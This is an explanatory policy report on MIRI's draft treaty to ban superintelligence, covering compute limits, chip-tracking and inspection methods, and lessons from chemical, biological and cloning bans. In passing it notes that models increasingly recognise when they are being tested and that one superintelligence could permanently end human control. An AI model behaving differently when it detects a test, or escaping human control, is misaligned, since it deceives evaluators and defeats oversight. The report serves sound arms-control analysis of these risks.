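The United States and China would form an executive council, which could admit other states later. The council would decide by consensus, so each member would have a veto. A technical body under the council would keep registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. The body's director-general could change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

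The earlier draft on the If Anyone Builds It website has a council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, which decides most questions by majority. The newer draft's council of two better reflects who holds power over AI, and it could probably act faster, but it weakens inspections. Both drafts let a state request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret site, a procedure taken from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A majority of the 15 could approve one, but the council of two must be unanimous. On a literal reading, China could therefore block an inspection in China, and the United States could block one at home. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence services.

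Other governments would have to accept limits they had no vote on. Their main incentive to join is that only members could buy AI chips freely and run large clusters of them. The draft provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, force against a state that refused to join and tried to build superintelligence anyway.

Taiwan matters to a treaty because its largest chipmaker, TSMC, produces about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, but China claims the island and is unlikely to accept it as an ordinary member. The drafters point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), although it is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

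### What developers could still train

The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use.

| Operations | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | Up to a week | Small research models |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve | A week to two years | GPT-3 (2020), about 3 × 10²³ |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, apart from exemptions | More than two years | DeepSeek-V3, 3 × 10²⁴; OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 5 × 10²⁴; GPT-4, over 10²⁵ |

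For a run in the middle band, the developer would report its plans in advance and show the technical body all the code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site, check that the code used only methods from an approved list, and approve the run in writing. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and stop the run if its abilities looked worrying. In the September version, a developer could go ahead if the agency did not reply within 30 days. The November version has no such default, so either government could delay the other's medium-sized projects, for commercial reasons as well as safety.

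Developers had already gone well past the limit by mid-2025, when between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ operations. MIRI's *Summary*, published in 2026, cites an estimate that about 30 had passed 10²⁵ by 2025, with GPT-4 the first. The agreement would not require anyone to delete these models. People have already downloaded many of them, so the drafters consider it impossible to stop their use and try only to prevent large modifications. The most capable AI in the world would then be the best that existed when the agreement took effect, and it would be more capable with each year of delay.

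### Why a limit on computing wears out

A limit on operations loses its force as training methods improve. The drafters use an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. If an ability takes C₀ operations today, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / 3ᵗ

If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, it falls a hundredfold in about 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3). An ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would then take 10²², which the draft lets anyone use without permission. Sixteen H100s now need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. To produce the same ability, they would need eight months after one year of progress, twelve weeks after two, and nine days after four.

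The threefold figure comes from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the requirement halves about every eight months, though anything from 5 to 14 months was plausible. Across that range, the hundredfold drop would take between 2.8 and 7.8 years.

The council could keep lowering the limits, but the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster would have to shrink at the same rate. It would fall from sixteen H100s to about five after one year, two after two years, and a fifth of a chip after four. An H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI, so by the fourth year inspectors would have to monitor people's home computers. The drafters doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

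Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing requirement about sevenfold by itself, equal to nearly two years of average progress. An approach to AI unlike today's neural networks might need very few chips.

For these reasons the draft restricts research as well as training. The restrictions cover research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training across scattered sites, and the design of better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit, and members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal.

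The closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. An American ban on AI research would probably face the same First Amendment challenge.

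Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that a research ban would cut total research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most researchers obey the law and investors would leave. If progress slowed in proportion, the hundredfold drop would take 42 years instead of 4.2, even at the 10 percent figure. Scher calls the guess speculative, and progress might not slow in proportion, because a small group with one very good idea could achieve more than its share of the effort suggests. Still, the calculation shows that the training limit would remain effective for decades only if the research ban worked, and the research ban is harder to verify.

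### How the agreement would end

The agreement has no end date. The drafters suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have spent years solving problems and agree that their methods work, provided there are strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment or concentrated power first. None of these conditions appears in the treaty articles. Changing an article requires the council's consensus, so the ban would last until the United States and China both wanted to lift it, however strong the scientific case for doing so.

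The condition about alignment is also hard to meet under the ban. Researchers would have to build their track record on models about as capable as existing ones, and nobody knows whether success with those would carry over to a superintelligence. Dean Ball raised a similar objection to the 2025 statement.

A state could leave after giving 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The drafters admit this would be hard to enforce, since sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

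### Finding the chips

Most of the detailed work on detecting violations comes from MIRI, which wants a ban to succeed, but its researchers openly acknowledge the gaps. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a 2025 talk about an earlier version of the treaty, Scher said small data centres and the research ban would be the hardest to check.

Inspectors would first establish where the chips are. Each member would have 120 days to register every cluster above the 16-chip limit and move it to a declared site. Members would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. How easy an undeclared cluster is to find depends on its size.

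| Cluster (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Planned registration | Ease of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Uncertain |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Starting to get difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Difficult |

The registration dates come from an appendix to the draft. For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, each date falls at or shortly before the time when a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden training run. But the dates conflict with the treaty text, which gives members 120 days to register everything. The appendix allows two years for the smallest clusters, so a government that followed that schedule would be in breach of the treaty for most of that time.

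Large clusters of AI chips are easier to detect than small ones largely because they use more electricity. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before any cooling, along with substations and transmission lines that satellites can photograph. Sixteen need about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as four or five electric ovens. To find clusters that small, investigators would depend on sales records, mandatory reporting and whistleblowers.

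*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the broadest survey of verification methods, recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because a lost or stolen AI chip looks like any other computer equipment from a distance. New chips are much easier to track because few companies produce them. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes most of the processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher estimates that only about three factories make the main processors. China's own chip industry is partly outside this bottleneck, so tracking would need Chinese cooperation at the factory as well as at the data centre.

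Chips that have already left the factory are a bigger problem. In 2025, the MIRI drafters estimated that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, a range that shows how uncertain the number is. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that year that there was no evidence of chips being diverted, but at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he testified that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. If Nvidia was unaware of this for so long, its sales records are an incomplete guide to where its chips are.

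Chips smuggled past American export controls would not necessarily be hidden from a treaty inspector. Many may be in ordinary commercial data centres, where the Chinese government could find and declare them if it wanted to. But American officials don't know how many smuggled chips to expect, so they couldn't tell a complete declaration from a partial one.

Inspectors can count declared chips to confirm that they are where they should be, but the count can't prove that there are no others. The number missing matters more than the percentage. If inspectors accounted for 99 percent of ten million chips, 100,000 would still be missing. It would be hard to hide that many in one place, but they would be very hard to find if they were scattered in small groups.

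A system of checks can be useful without being perfect. Scher and Thiergart assume an opponent willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating, and suggest that checks should make a forbidden training run more than 100 times slower. By the formula above, threefold annual progress would cancel a hundredfold slowdown in 4.2 years. Without a research ban, chip tracking could therefore provide a delay of about that long, but not of decades.

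### What an inspector could learn on site

Inside a declared data centre, inspectors can count chips, check serial numbers and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that inspectors could start within a year. The IAEA already does similar work at nuclear sites, where it has more than 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals.

It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. The draft would let companies keep running existing AI models, so inspectors would need to tell whether chips were doing that or training a new model. Chips exchange far more data during training than when they answer users' questions, and one promising method relies on this difference. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and restrict the connections between groups. The groups could then answer questions but not train a large model together. This needs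 only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. But it might also block legitimate work that moves a lot of data, such as generating video, and better methods of training over slow connections would make it less effective.

Inspectors could instead ask the operator to record every job and then rerun a sample on computers elsewhere to see whether the results match. That would be stronger evidence, but both governments would have to trust those computers. They would also have to reveal code that Scher and Thiergart expect could one day be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

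In the longer run, a chip or a tamper-proof processor beside it might report the chip's activity. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that the separate processor would take one or two years to develop and about another year to produce and install. A year later, the MIRI drafters knew of no significant progress on secure chips and still expected them to take two to five years.

This delay could cause problems because the draft requires operators to switch off AI hardware if inspectors can't be sufficiently sure what it is doing. If governments signed before better methods were ready, they would have to station inspectors in data centres full time, accept weaker evidence than the text requires, or shut down services that people use every day. The draft also allows less physical access to sensitive facilities such as military data centres. Neither side would sign without that concession, but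 each would probably want to inspect those facilities most.

### What people could reveal

A secret project also needs people. The MIRI drafters counted 2,708 contributors listed for six leading models, including GPT-5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2, and estimated from this that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. Scher puts the wider group whose work might matter in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

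Inspectors could use interviews to check whether someone's account of a new job matches the records and what colleagues say. Interviews are cheap, and international inspectors already have the right to interview staff at chemical plants. But a well-briefed employee can lie, and lie detectors are not reliable enough to prove it.

A whistleblower can reveal a project that satellites would miss. The draft protects informants from retaliation, cancels any confidentiality agreement that would silence them, and offers asylum to them and their families. Paying informants might also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The drafters hesitate to copy this because a government may see it as paying its citizens to betray their country.

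A large secret project is much more likely to be reported by an insider than a small one. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 percent. With 20 people, it is 18 percent. The real chances would depend on how afraid people were, which varies a great deal between countries, so a lack of reports from a closed society would be weak evidence that it had no secret project.

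### Checking a ban on research

Scher lists 28 possible ways to check research restrictions. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for supervising organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking what known chips are doing, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. But Scher marks five of the 28 as not really verification, including one in which world leaders publicly declare that taking part in a secret project is a serious offence.

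Declared companies would be easier to monitor than hidden ones. Auditors could work there full time, as federal inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. To protect trade secrets, an AI system could check a company's code and report only whether it breaks the rules. Similar tools already look for bugs, but nobody has shown that one could withstand a determined attempt to fool it. Inspectors could also test new models for unexplained improvement. If computing and methods are both frozen, AI should stop getting better, so a sudden gain would be a reason to investigate. It would not prove a violation, because experts are poor at predicting what a model will be able to do, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

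Secret research is much harder to detect because it can use so few chips. A 2025 study by Barnett, which Scher cites, found that about half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. The draft lets anyone own twice that many without monitoring. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster as small as eight H100s.

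A treaty would have some protection against secret research because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Researchers therefore have to test promising ideas with more computing power, which is easier to detect. Inspectors at the large declared sites would also look for unfamiliar methods in any training run they were asked to approve. A secret group could make a discovery, but it would have trouble using it on the computers at those sites.

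The table compares the main methods. The development times are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from 2024, where they give one.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and physical counts | Declared chips are still in place | Under a year |
| Satellite images | Large data centres exist | Available, but can't tell AI sites from others |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where a chip is | 2 to 4 years |
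| Restricted connections between chips | Chips can't easily join a large training run | Small changes to existing equipment |
| Repeating a sample of jobs | Declared work really took place | Needs a data centre both sides trust |
| Tamper-proof processor beside the chip | What a chip is doing | 2 to 3 years, including installation |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | A secret project exists | Under a year |
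| AI review of code | A declared company is breaking the research rules | Related tools exist, but need to be harder to fool |

The verification methods that are ready now mostly depend on access and on people, while methods for checking remotely still need development. Scher and Thiergart are fairly optimistic, because physical access can often replace the missing technology. Chinese inspectors in American data centres, and American inspectors in Chinese ones, could learn a great deal with cameras and a list of serial numbers, but both governments would have to make the political decision to let them in.

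### When AI does the research

Monitoring researchers becomes less useful as AI takes over their work. A secret project has needed both scarce experts and chips, but once AI can do most of the research, Scher notes, it will need only the chips. Anyone with a copy of a capable model can make more, and a copy can't defect as a human researcher might.

Inspectors would then have to check what existing models were working on, as well as whether anyone was training new ones. Software could scan every request and answer for forbidden research, and many companies already scan for attempts to make weapons. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so scanning would give real confidence only if it covered nearly every relevant cluster in the world. Another option is to make chips that run only approved models, though the nearest precedent, copy protection for films and music, has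 a poor record. Close surveillance of an AI system does raise fewer objections than close surveillance of a person.

The MIRI drafters thought in late 2025 that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. They left out detailed monitoring of existing models because, as of August 2025, those models did not obviously seem capable of advancing AI research much. That is no longer a safe assumption, given METR's November 2026 findings about Anthropic. An agreement signed now would need such monitoring from the start, and the drafters warn that it may become impossible if AI keeps improving.

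## What does the ban on chemical weapons show?

The challenge inspections in MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. The convention bans a whole class of weapon but lets a large civilian industry keep using many of the same chemicals. A superintelligence ban would have to do much the same with computer chips. MIRI says in the draft that it drew heavily on earlier treaties, and the convention comes closest to what it wants.

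### A definition based on purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its intended purpose. A list of forbidden poisons would have been the simplest rule, but chemists can invent new poisons, and some old ones have enormous civilian uses. Chlorine, which German troops released at Ypres in 1915, also disinfects drinking water.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the Chemical Weapons Convention and publishes its text. The treaty's definition of chemical weapons covers every toxic chemical and its ingredients, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if the "types and quantities" fit those purposes, which include industry, farming, medicine, research, police work and protection against chemical weapons. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

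Because the rule refers to purpose, it covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. Its wording on types and quantities gives inspectors a way to test an owner's stated purpose. For example, a pesticide maker would have to explain why it holds a hundred times the ingredients its output requires.

Since inspectors can't see intentions, the treaty also has three lists, called schedules, that specify what companies must report. OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) gives the criteria for each list, and the treaty's annexes give the thresholds.

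| List | Kind of chemical | Example | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Little or no peaceful use | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 grams |
| Schedule 2 | Some legitimate uses, no large commercial production | Thiodiglycol, for inks and mustard gas | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne |
| Schedule 3 | Large commercial production | Phosgene, for plastics | 30 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Most of the rest | Many solvents | 200 tonnes, or 30 for some types |

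A poison that is missing from the lists is still illegal as a weapon. In March 2018 attackers whom Britain identified as Russian military intelligence officers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury. They used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. It was not on any of the lists, but the general purpose criterion already outlawed it. Members then added Novichoks to Schedule 1. This change, the first ever made to the lists, took effect in June 2020.

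### Inspections, routine and otherwise

Most inspections are routine visits to sites that a government has declared. By the end of August 2025, the OPCW had carried out 3,518 inspections at weapons sites and 4,891 at industrial plants in more than 80 countries. The industrial inspections average about 170 a year, so private companies can evidently tolerate international inspectors. Companies also have a commercial reason to accept them, because countries in the treaty may not trade Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals with countries outside it.

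Any member can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The inspectors give 12 hours' notice before they land, and the country must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival, so it has five days at most to hide any evidence. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote against it.

No one has ever requested a challenge inspection, as OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms. In the treaty's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but never used the procedure to prove them. A government that requests an inspection may reveal how it got its information, prompt a request in return, and look foolish if inspectors find nothing. Members have preferred milder steps, such as inviting OPCW experts in after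 a poisoning. In March 2026, France and other states used another procedure, which lets members ask the council to obtain an explanation from a suspected violator, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter cheating, but none has ever taken place, so we can't tell how much. Some members are not ready to receive one. As of May 2025, 51 had not told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter the country. An AI treaty that depended on challenge inspections to find secret data centres would therefore copy the least tested part of the convention.

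### The declared weapons are gone

OPCW (2023) put its membership at 193 states. Eight countries declared stockpiles of chemical weapons, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. On 7 July 2023, workers in Kentucky destroyed the last American rocket filled with sarin, which brought the total destroyed to 72,304 tonnes and left no declared stockpile anywhere. Fourteen countries had also declared 97 chemical weapons factories, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use.

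The treaty's final deadline for destroying stockpiles was 2012, but the work finished 11 years late. Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, recalls in a speech that the treaty had no legal basis for an extension. After what Uzumcu (2024) describes as lengthy and sometimes fierce debates, members let the countries with the largest stockpiles keep destroying them after the deadline, with extra reporting. The delay did little harm, because old rockets in a guarded bunker don't become more dangerous each year. A similar delay in shutting down AI clusters could do more harm, because a country could keep using them in the meantime.

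### What Syria kept

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Its government declared more than 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and in January 2016 the OPCW confirmed that all the declared chemicals had been destroyed. But Syrian forces used sarin against civilians in Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and a chlorine attack hit Douma in 2018 (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

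From 2014 on, OPCW staff doubted Syria's declaration. They raised 26 questions about it and settled only seven. In 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian government forces were behind several chemical attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes this finding as the organisation's first formal accusation that a member had used chemical weapons. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. None of this made President Bashar al-Assad's government hand over the weapons.

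Inspectors found Syria's undeclared chemical weapons only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government invited in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* reports that in May 2026 they recovered more than 70 rockets and bombs, along with ingredients for sarin. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that the OPCW confirmed in August that 42 of the bombs had been destroyed. Syria had originally declared 26 sites, but the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) says that more than 100 others may have been involved, and that 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from one of them after inspectors had learned of the site. Syria's ambassador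 to the OPCW told Flatoff that he doesn't expect there ever to be a fully accurate declaration.

A challenge inspection might have helped earlier. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2019 law journal article, argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one after Douma instead of bombing Syrian sites. But OPCW teams were already working in the country. They didn't know which sites to inspect, and the government wasn't willing to let them in.

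Even the discovery of the rockets didn't settle the matter for everyone. Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had compromised itself long ago and that others must check its findings (United Nations, *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*). Under a ban on superintelligence, governments will find computer logs easier to dispute than rockets.

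### Russia, and a cult in Tokyo

The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, the largest in the world. The Salisbury poisoning came five months later, and in 2020 a Novichok nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia denies responsibility for both poisonings and is still a member of the OPCW. In its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government accuses Russia of "habitual use of prohibited chemicals" and also raises reports of chemical attacks in Sudan.

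The best-known chemical attack by a non-state group took place before the convention was in force. On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring thousands. Police had found traces of sarin production near the cult's compound months earlier, but making the gas was not yet a crime in Japan. A treaty binds only governments, which must each pass laws to bind everyone else, and many are slow to do so. Of the 24 states in a United Nations conference on banning such weapons from the Middle East, the OPCW counts 14 with comprehensive laws, five with partial ones and five with none. Two of those last five are outside the treaty.

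Aum spent $30 million on its sarin programme, according to an often-quoted estimate. At 2025 prices, that would have bought about 960 H100s, which at peak speed would take 12 days to reach the 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft. A training run of that size is well below the 2026 frontier, so it wouldn't produce a superintelligence, but private groups can clearly raise that much money.

Aum killed far fewer people than it hoped to because its sarin was impure and its members spread it by poking holes in plastic bags with umbrellas. Poison is hard to deliver, whereas a dangerous AI system would need only an internet connection to cause harm.

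### A similar ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, also forbids a whole class of weapon and has 189 members, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, signed it in 1972, and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites to turn diseases such as anthrax, smallpox and plague into weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted to it in 1992.

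The OPCW recognised within about a year that Syria's declaration was incomplete, while the Soviet programme went largely unexposed for some 15 years. This comparison makes inspections look a little more effective than they are, because Syria was a small country at war that had just used its weapons in public, and the Soviet Union was a closed superpower. Inspections also failed to reveal Russia's Novichoks. Inspections seem much better at giving warning than at stopping a determined government.

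A superintelligence treaty would partly resemble both the chemical and the biological weapons conventions. Inspectors can count the equipment that large training runs need, as they counted chemical shells and factories. Research on better algorithms is more like work on germs, since a small team can do it in an ordinary building and most of what it produces is knowledge.

### How superintelligence differs

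The chemical weapons ban succeeded partly because the great powers no longer wanted the weapons. Soldiers in masks and protective suits can keep fighting, wind can blow the gas back, and nuclear weapons deter an enemy better. In 1985, eight years before the treaty opened for signature, Congress ordered the US Army to destroy most of its stockpile. Lena Trabucco, who studies military AI at the University of Copenhagen, argues in an essay for the Hoover Institution that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. She is writing about autonomous weapons, but her point applies more strongly to a system that could plan better than any general. Her point applies less, and the chemical weapons ban becomes a more useful precedent, if governments come to believe that nobody could control such a system, because a weapon that attacks its owner has no military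 value.

Civilian use also makes superintelligence harder to ban than chemical weapons. Nobody running a chlorine plant produces tonnes of sarin by accident, but a laboratory that only wants a better programming assistant might develop superintelligence without realising it. Giving up sarin cost the chemical industry almost nothing, since sarin has hardly any peaceful use, whereas AI companies would lose what they expect to be their best product.

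AI hardware is easier to track than chemicals, since many countries can make the ingredients for nerve gas but very few factories make AI chips. Trained models, however, are harder to track than finished chemical weapons. Burning a tonne of mustard gas destroys it, but someone who deletes a trained model may have kept a copy on a few hard drives. Trabucco similarly notes that inspectors could count and destroy chemical stockpiles, but algorithms leave few physical traces.

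Governments also knew from experience what gas does. It killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, and in 1988 Iraq used it to kill thousands of Kurdish civilians in Halabja. Still, 78 years passed between the gas attack at Ypres in 1915 and the convention in 1993. Superintelligence has no such record of harm. States can act before a disaster. In 1995 they banned blinding lasers, which no army had yet used on a large scale, but few generals thought they needed these weapons.

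### What a treaty could copy

The general purpose criterion would be worth adapting. A treaty could forbid every training run above a low limit except for listed purposes, and require the type and amount of computing to fit the purpose. A company that says it is designing drugs has no obvious need to train a model on most of the internet. The rule would also cover methods not yet invented, which a list of forbidden techniques would miss. The rule wouldn't address accidents, though, so the treaty would still need a limit that applies whatever the purpose.

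The schedules show how to treat different risks differently, but members update them too slowly for AI. The Novichok amendment took effect 27 months after the Salisbury poisoning. MIRI's drafters assume that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, which is almost twelvefold in 27 months. Under their draft, the director-general could change a limit immediately for 30 days, which is better suited to AI's rate of progress.

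However, MIRI's draft would be better with the convention's voting rule. Stopping a challenge inspection takes 31 votes under the convention, while either of the two governments on the council could stop one under the draft. The convention's rule is much stronger on paper, but it is doubtful that a superpower would respect it, since Congress passed a law in 1998 that lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on grounds of national security.

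The exemption for protective work might answer part of Dean Ball's objection that researchers can't make superintelligence safe without building parts of it. The convention lets each member keep up to a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medicine and defence, under inspection. A treaty could similarly license one or two laboratories to study dangerous AI. But sarin stays in its container unless someone opens it, and researchers could not rely on a system that makes its own plans to stay contained.

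### Why one missed violation matters more

The Chemical Weapons Convention survived the atrocities in Ghouta, Khan Shaykhun and Tokyo, and it still does good. Each weapon that inspectors destroy can no longer kill anyone, so a ban that stops most violations prevents most of the harm. But if a single superintelligence could permanently end human control, stopping most attempts to build one would not be enough.

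Suppose that 20 groups try to break a ban over its lifetime, and inspectors independently catch each with a probability of 95 percent. With chemical weapons, the ban would prevent about 95 percent of the harm. With superintelligence, the chance that at least one group succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

To bring that below 1 percent, inspectors would need about a 99.95 percent chance of catching each group, far higher than any arms inspectorate has achieved.

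The calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that every group that escapes detection would succeed and cause a catastrophe. Many secret projects would fail. Building a superintelligence would also probably take many large training runs, and each would give inspectors another chance to detect the project. If a project needs ten runs and inspectors have an independent 50 percent chance of noticing each one, they would miss all ten in only about one in 1,000 projects. But the chances may not be independent, because a hiding place that works once tends to keep working, as Syria's did for more than 12 years.

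## What does the ban on human reproductive cloning show?

As far as anyone knows, nobody has ever cloned a human being. People who want to stop superintelligence often cite this as proof that the world can choose not to use a technology. The record is impressive, especially compared with that of poison gas, which several governments have used despite promising not to. But law explains only part of the restraint on cloning.

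### From Dolly to a patchwork of laws

In February 1997 news leaked that scientists near Edinburgh had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. They had removed the DNA-carrying nucleus from a sheep's egg, fused the egg with a cell from another sheep, and used electricity to start it dividing. The method worked after about 250 failures. The law professor Henry Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, recalls that governments rushed to ban human cloning although nobody had tried it. The bans on reproductive cloning, which aims to produce a child with the same genes as another person, are therefore a rare case of lawmakers acting before any harm had occurred.

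The first binding international rule came 11 months later. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Additional Protocol for signature in January 1998. The protocol prohibits any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead, and allows no exceptions. It took effect in 2001 and binds only the states that ratify it. Britain and Germany never joined, though both forbid reproductive cloning under their own laws.

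Britain's law had a gap at first. A 1990 statute on fertility treatment defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation, and cloning doesn't involve fertilisation. In November 2001 the High Court therefore held that the statute didn't cover cloned embryos. Within three weeks Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. Parliament had time to close the gap because nobody had yet exploited it.

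The United States still has no federal statute against reproductive cloning. Both parties wanted to ban it, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for research. Scientists hoped to clone embryos from a patient's cells and, after a few days, take stem cells that could grow into tissue the patient's body wouldn't reject. Taking the cells destroys the embryo, and many Republicans wanted to ban this research too. In 2001 the House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 to forbid making any cloned human embryo, and it passed the bill again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. A Democratic bill against implanting cloned embryos failed in the House in 2007, by 204 votes to 213. According to The New Atlantis' *Part Four*, from a report that opposes both kinds of cloning, seven states banned both, ten banned only the reproductive kind, and more than half had no law on the subject.

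The FDA filled part of the gap in 1998 by claiming authority over cloning. It said that anyone who wanted to clone a person would need its permission, which it would refuse because of unresolved safety questions. So the only federal barrier in America is closer to the licensing that Tegmark wants for AI than to an outright ban.

### How the treaty failed

The United Nations split over research in the same way. After France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, the General Assembly set up a committee to consider one. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* records two rival drafts by 2003. Costa Rica wanted to ban all human cloning, and 45 states, including the United States, sponsored a resolution to do so. Belgium, China, Britain and 11 others sponsored an alternative that concentrated on reproductive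 cloning. In November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Islamic states, moved to postpone the matter for two years, and the motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions.

A year later delegates gave up on a treaty and settled for a declaration. The General Assembly adopted it on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It asks states to ban all human cloning insofar as it is "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Each side could interpret that clause in its own way, and the declaration is not legally binding. Seven delegations said afterwards that they had meant to vote in favour, which would have brought the total to 91 of 191 members, still less than half.

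Nobody had defended reproductive cloning. In the committee debate that February, Singapore's representative said that all states wanted to ban it and that opponents of cloning for medical research had "hijacked" this shared concern, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). Britain told the committee that its research would continue whatever the declaration said. Supporters of a total ban could have had a treaty against reproductive cloning alone, but many of them thought it wrong to create an embryo in order to destroy it, and such a treaty would have seemed to accept the practice.

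Campaigners against superintelligence could lose a treaty in the same way. Far more people oppose superintelligence than would accept MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations, and a government that insists on the limit may end up with no ban at all. But the campaigners have a better practical reason to insist on a wider ban than supporters of a total cloning ban had. A narrow ban on cloning can work because a cloned embryo can't become a person unless someone implants it. A laboratory could build superintelligence by accident while doing work that a narrow ban permits.

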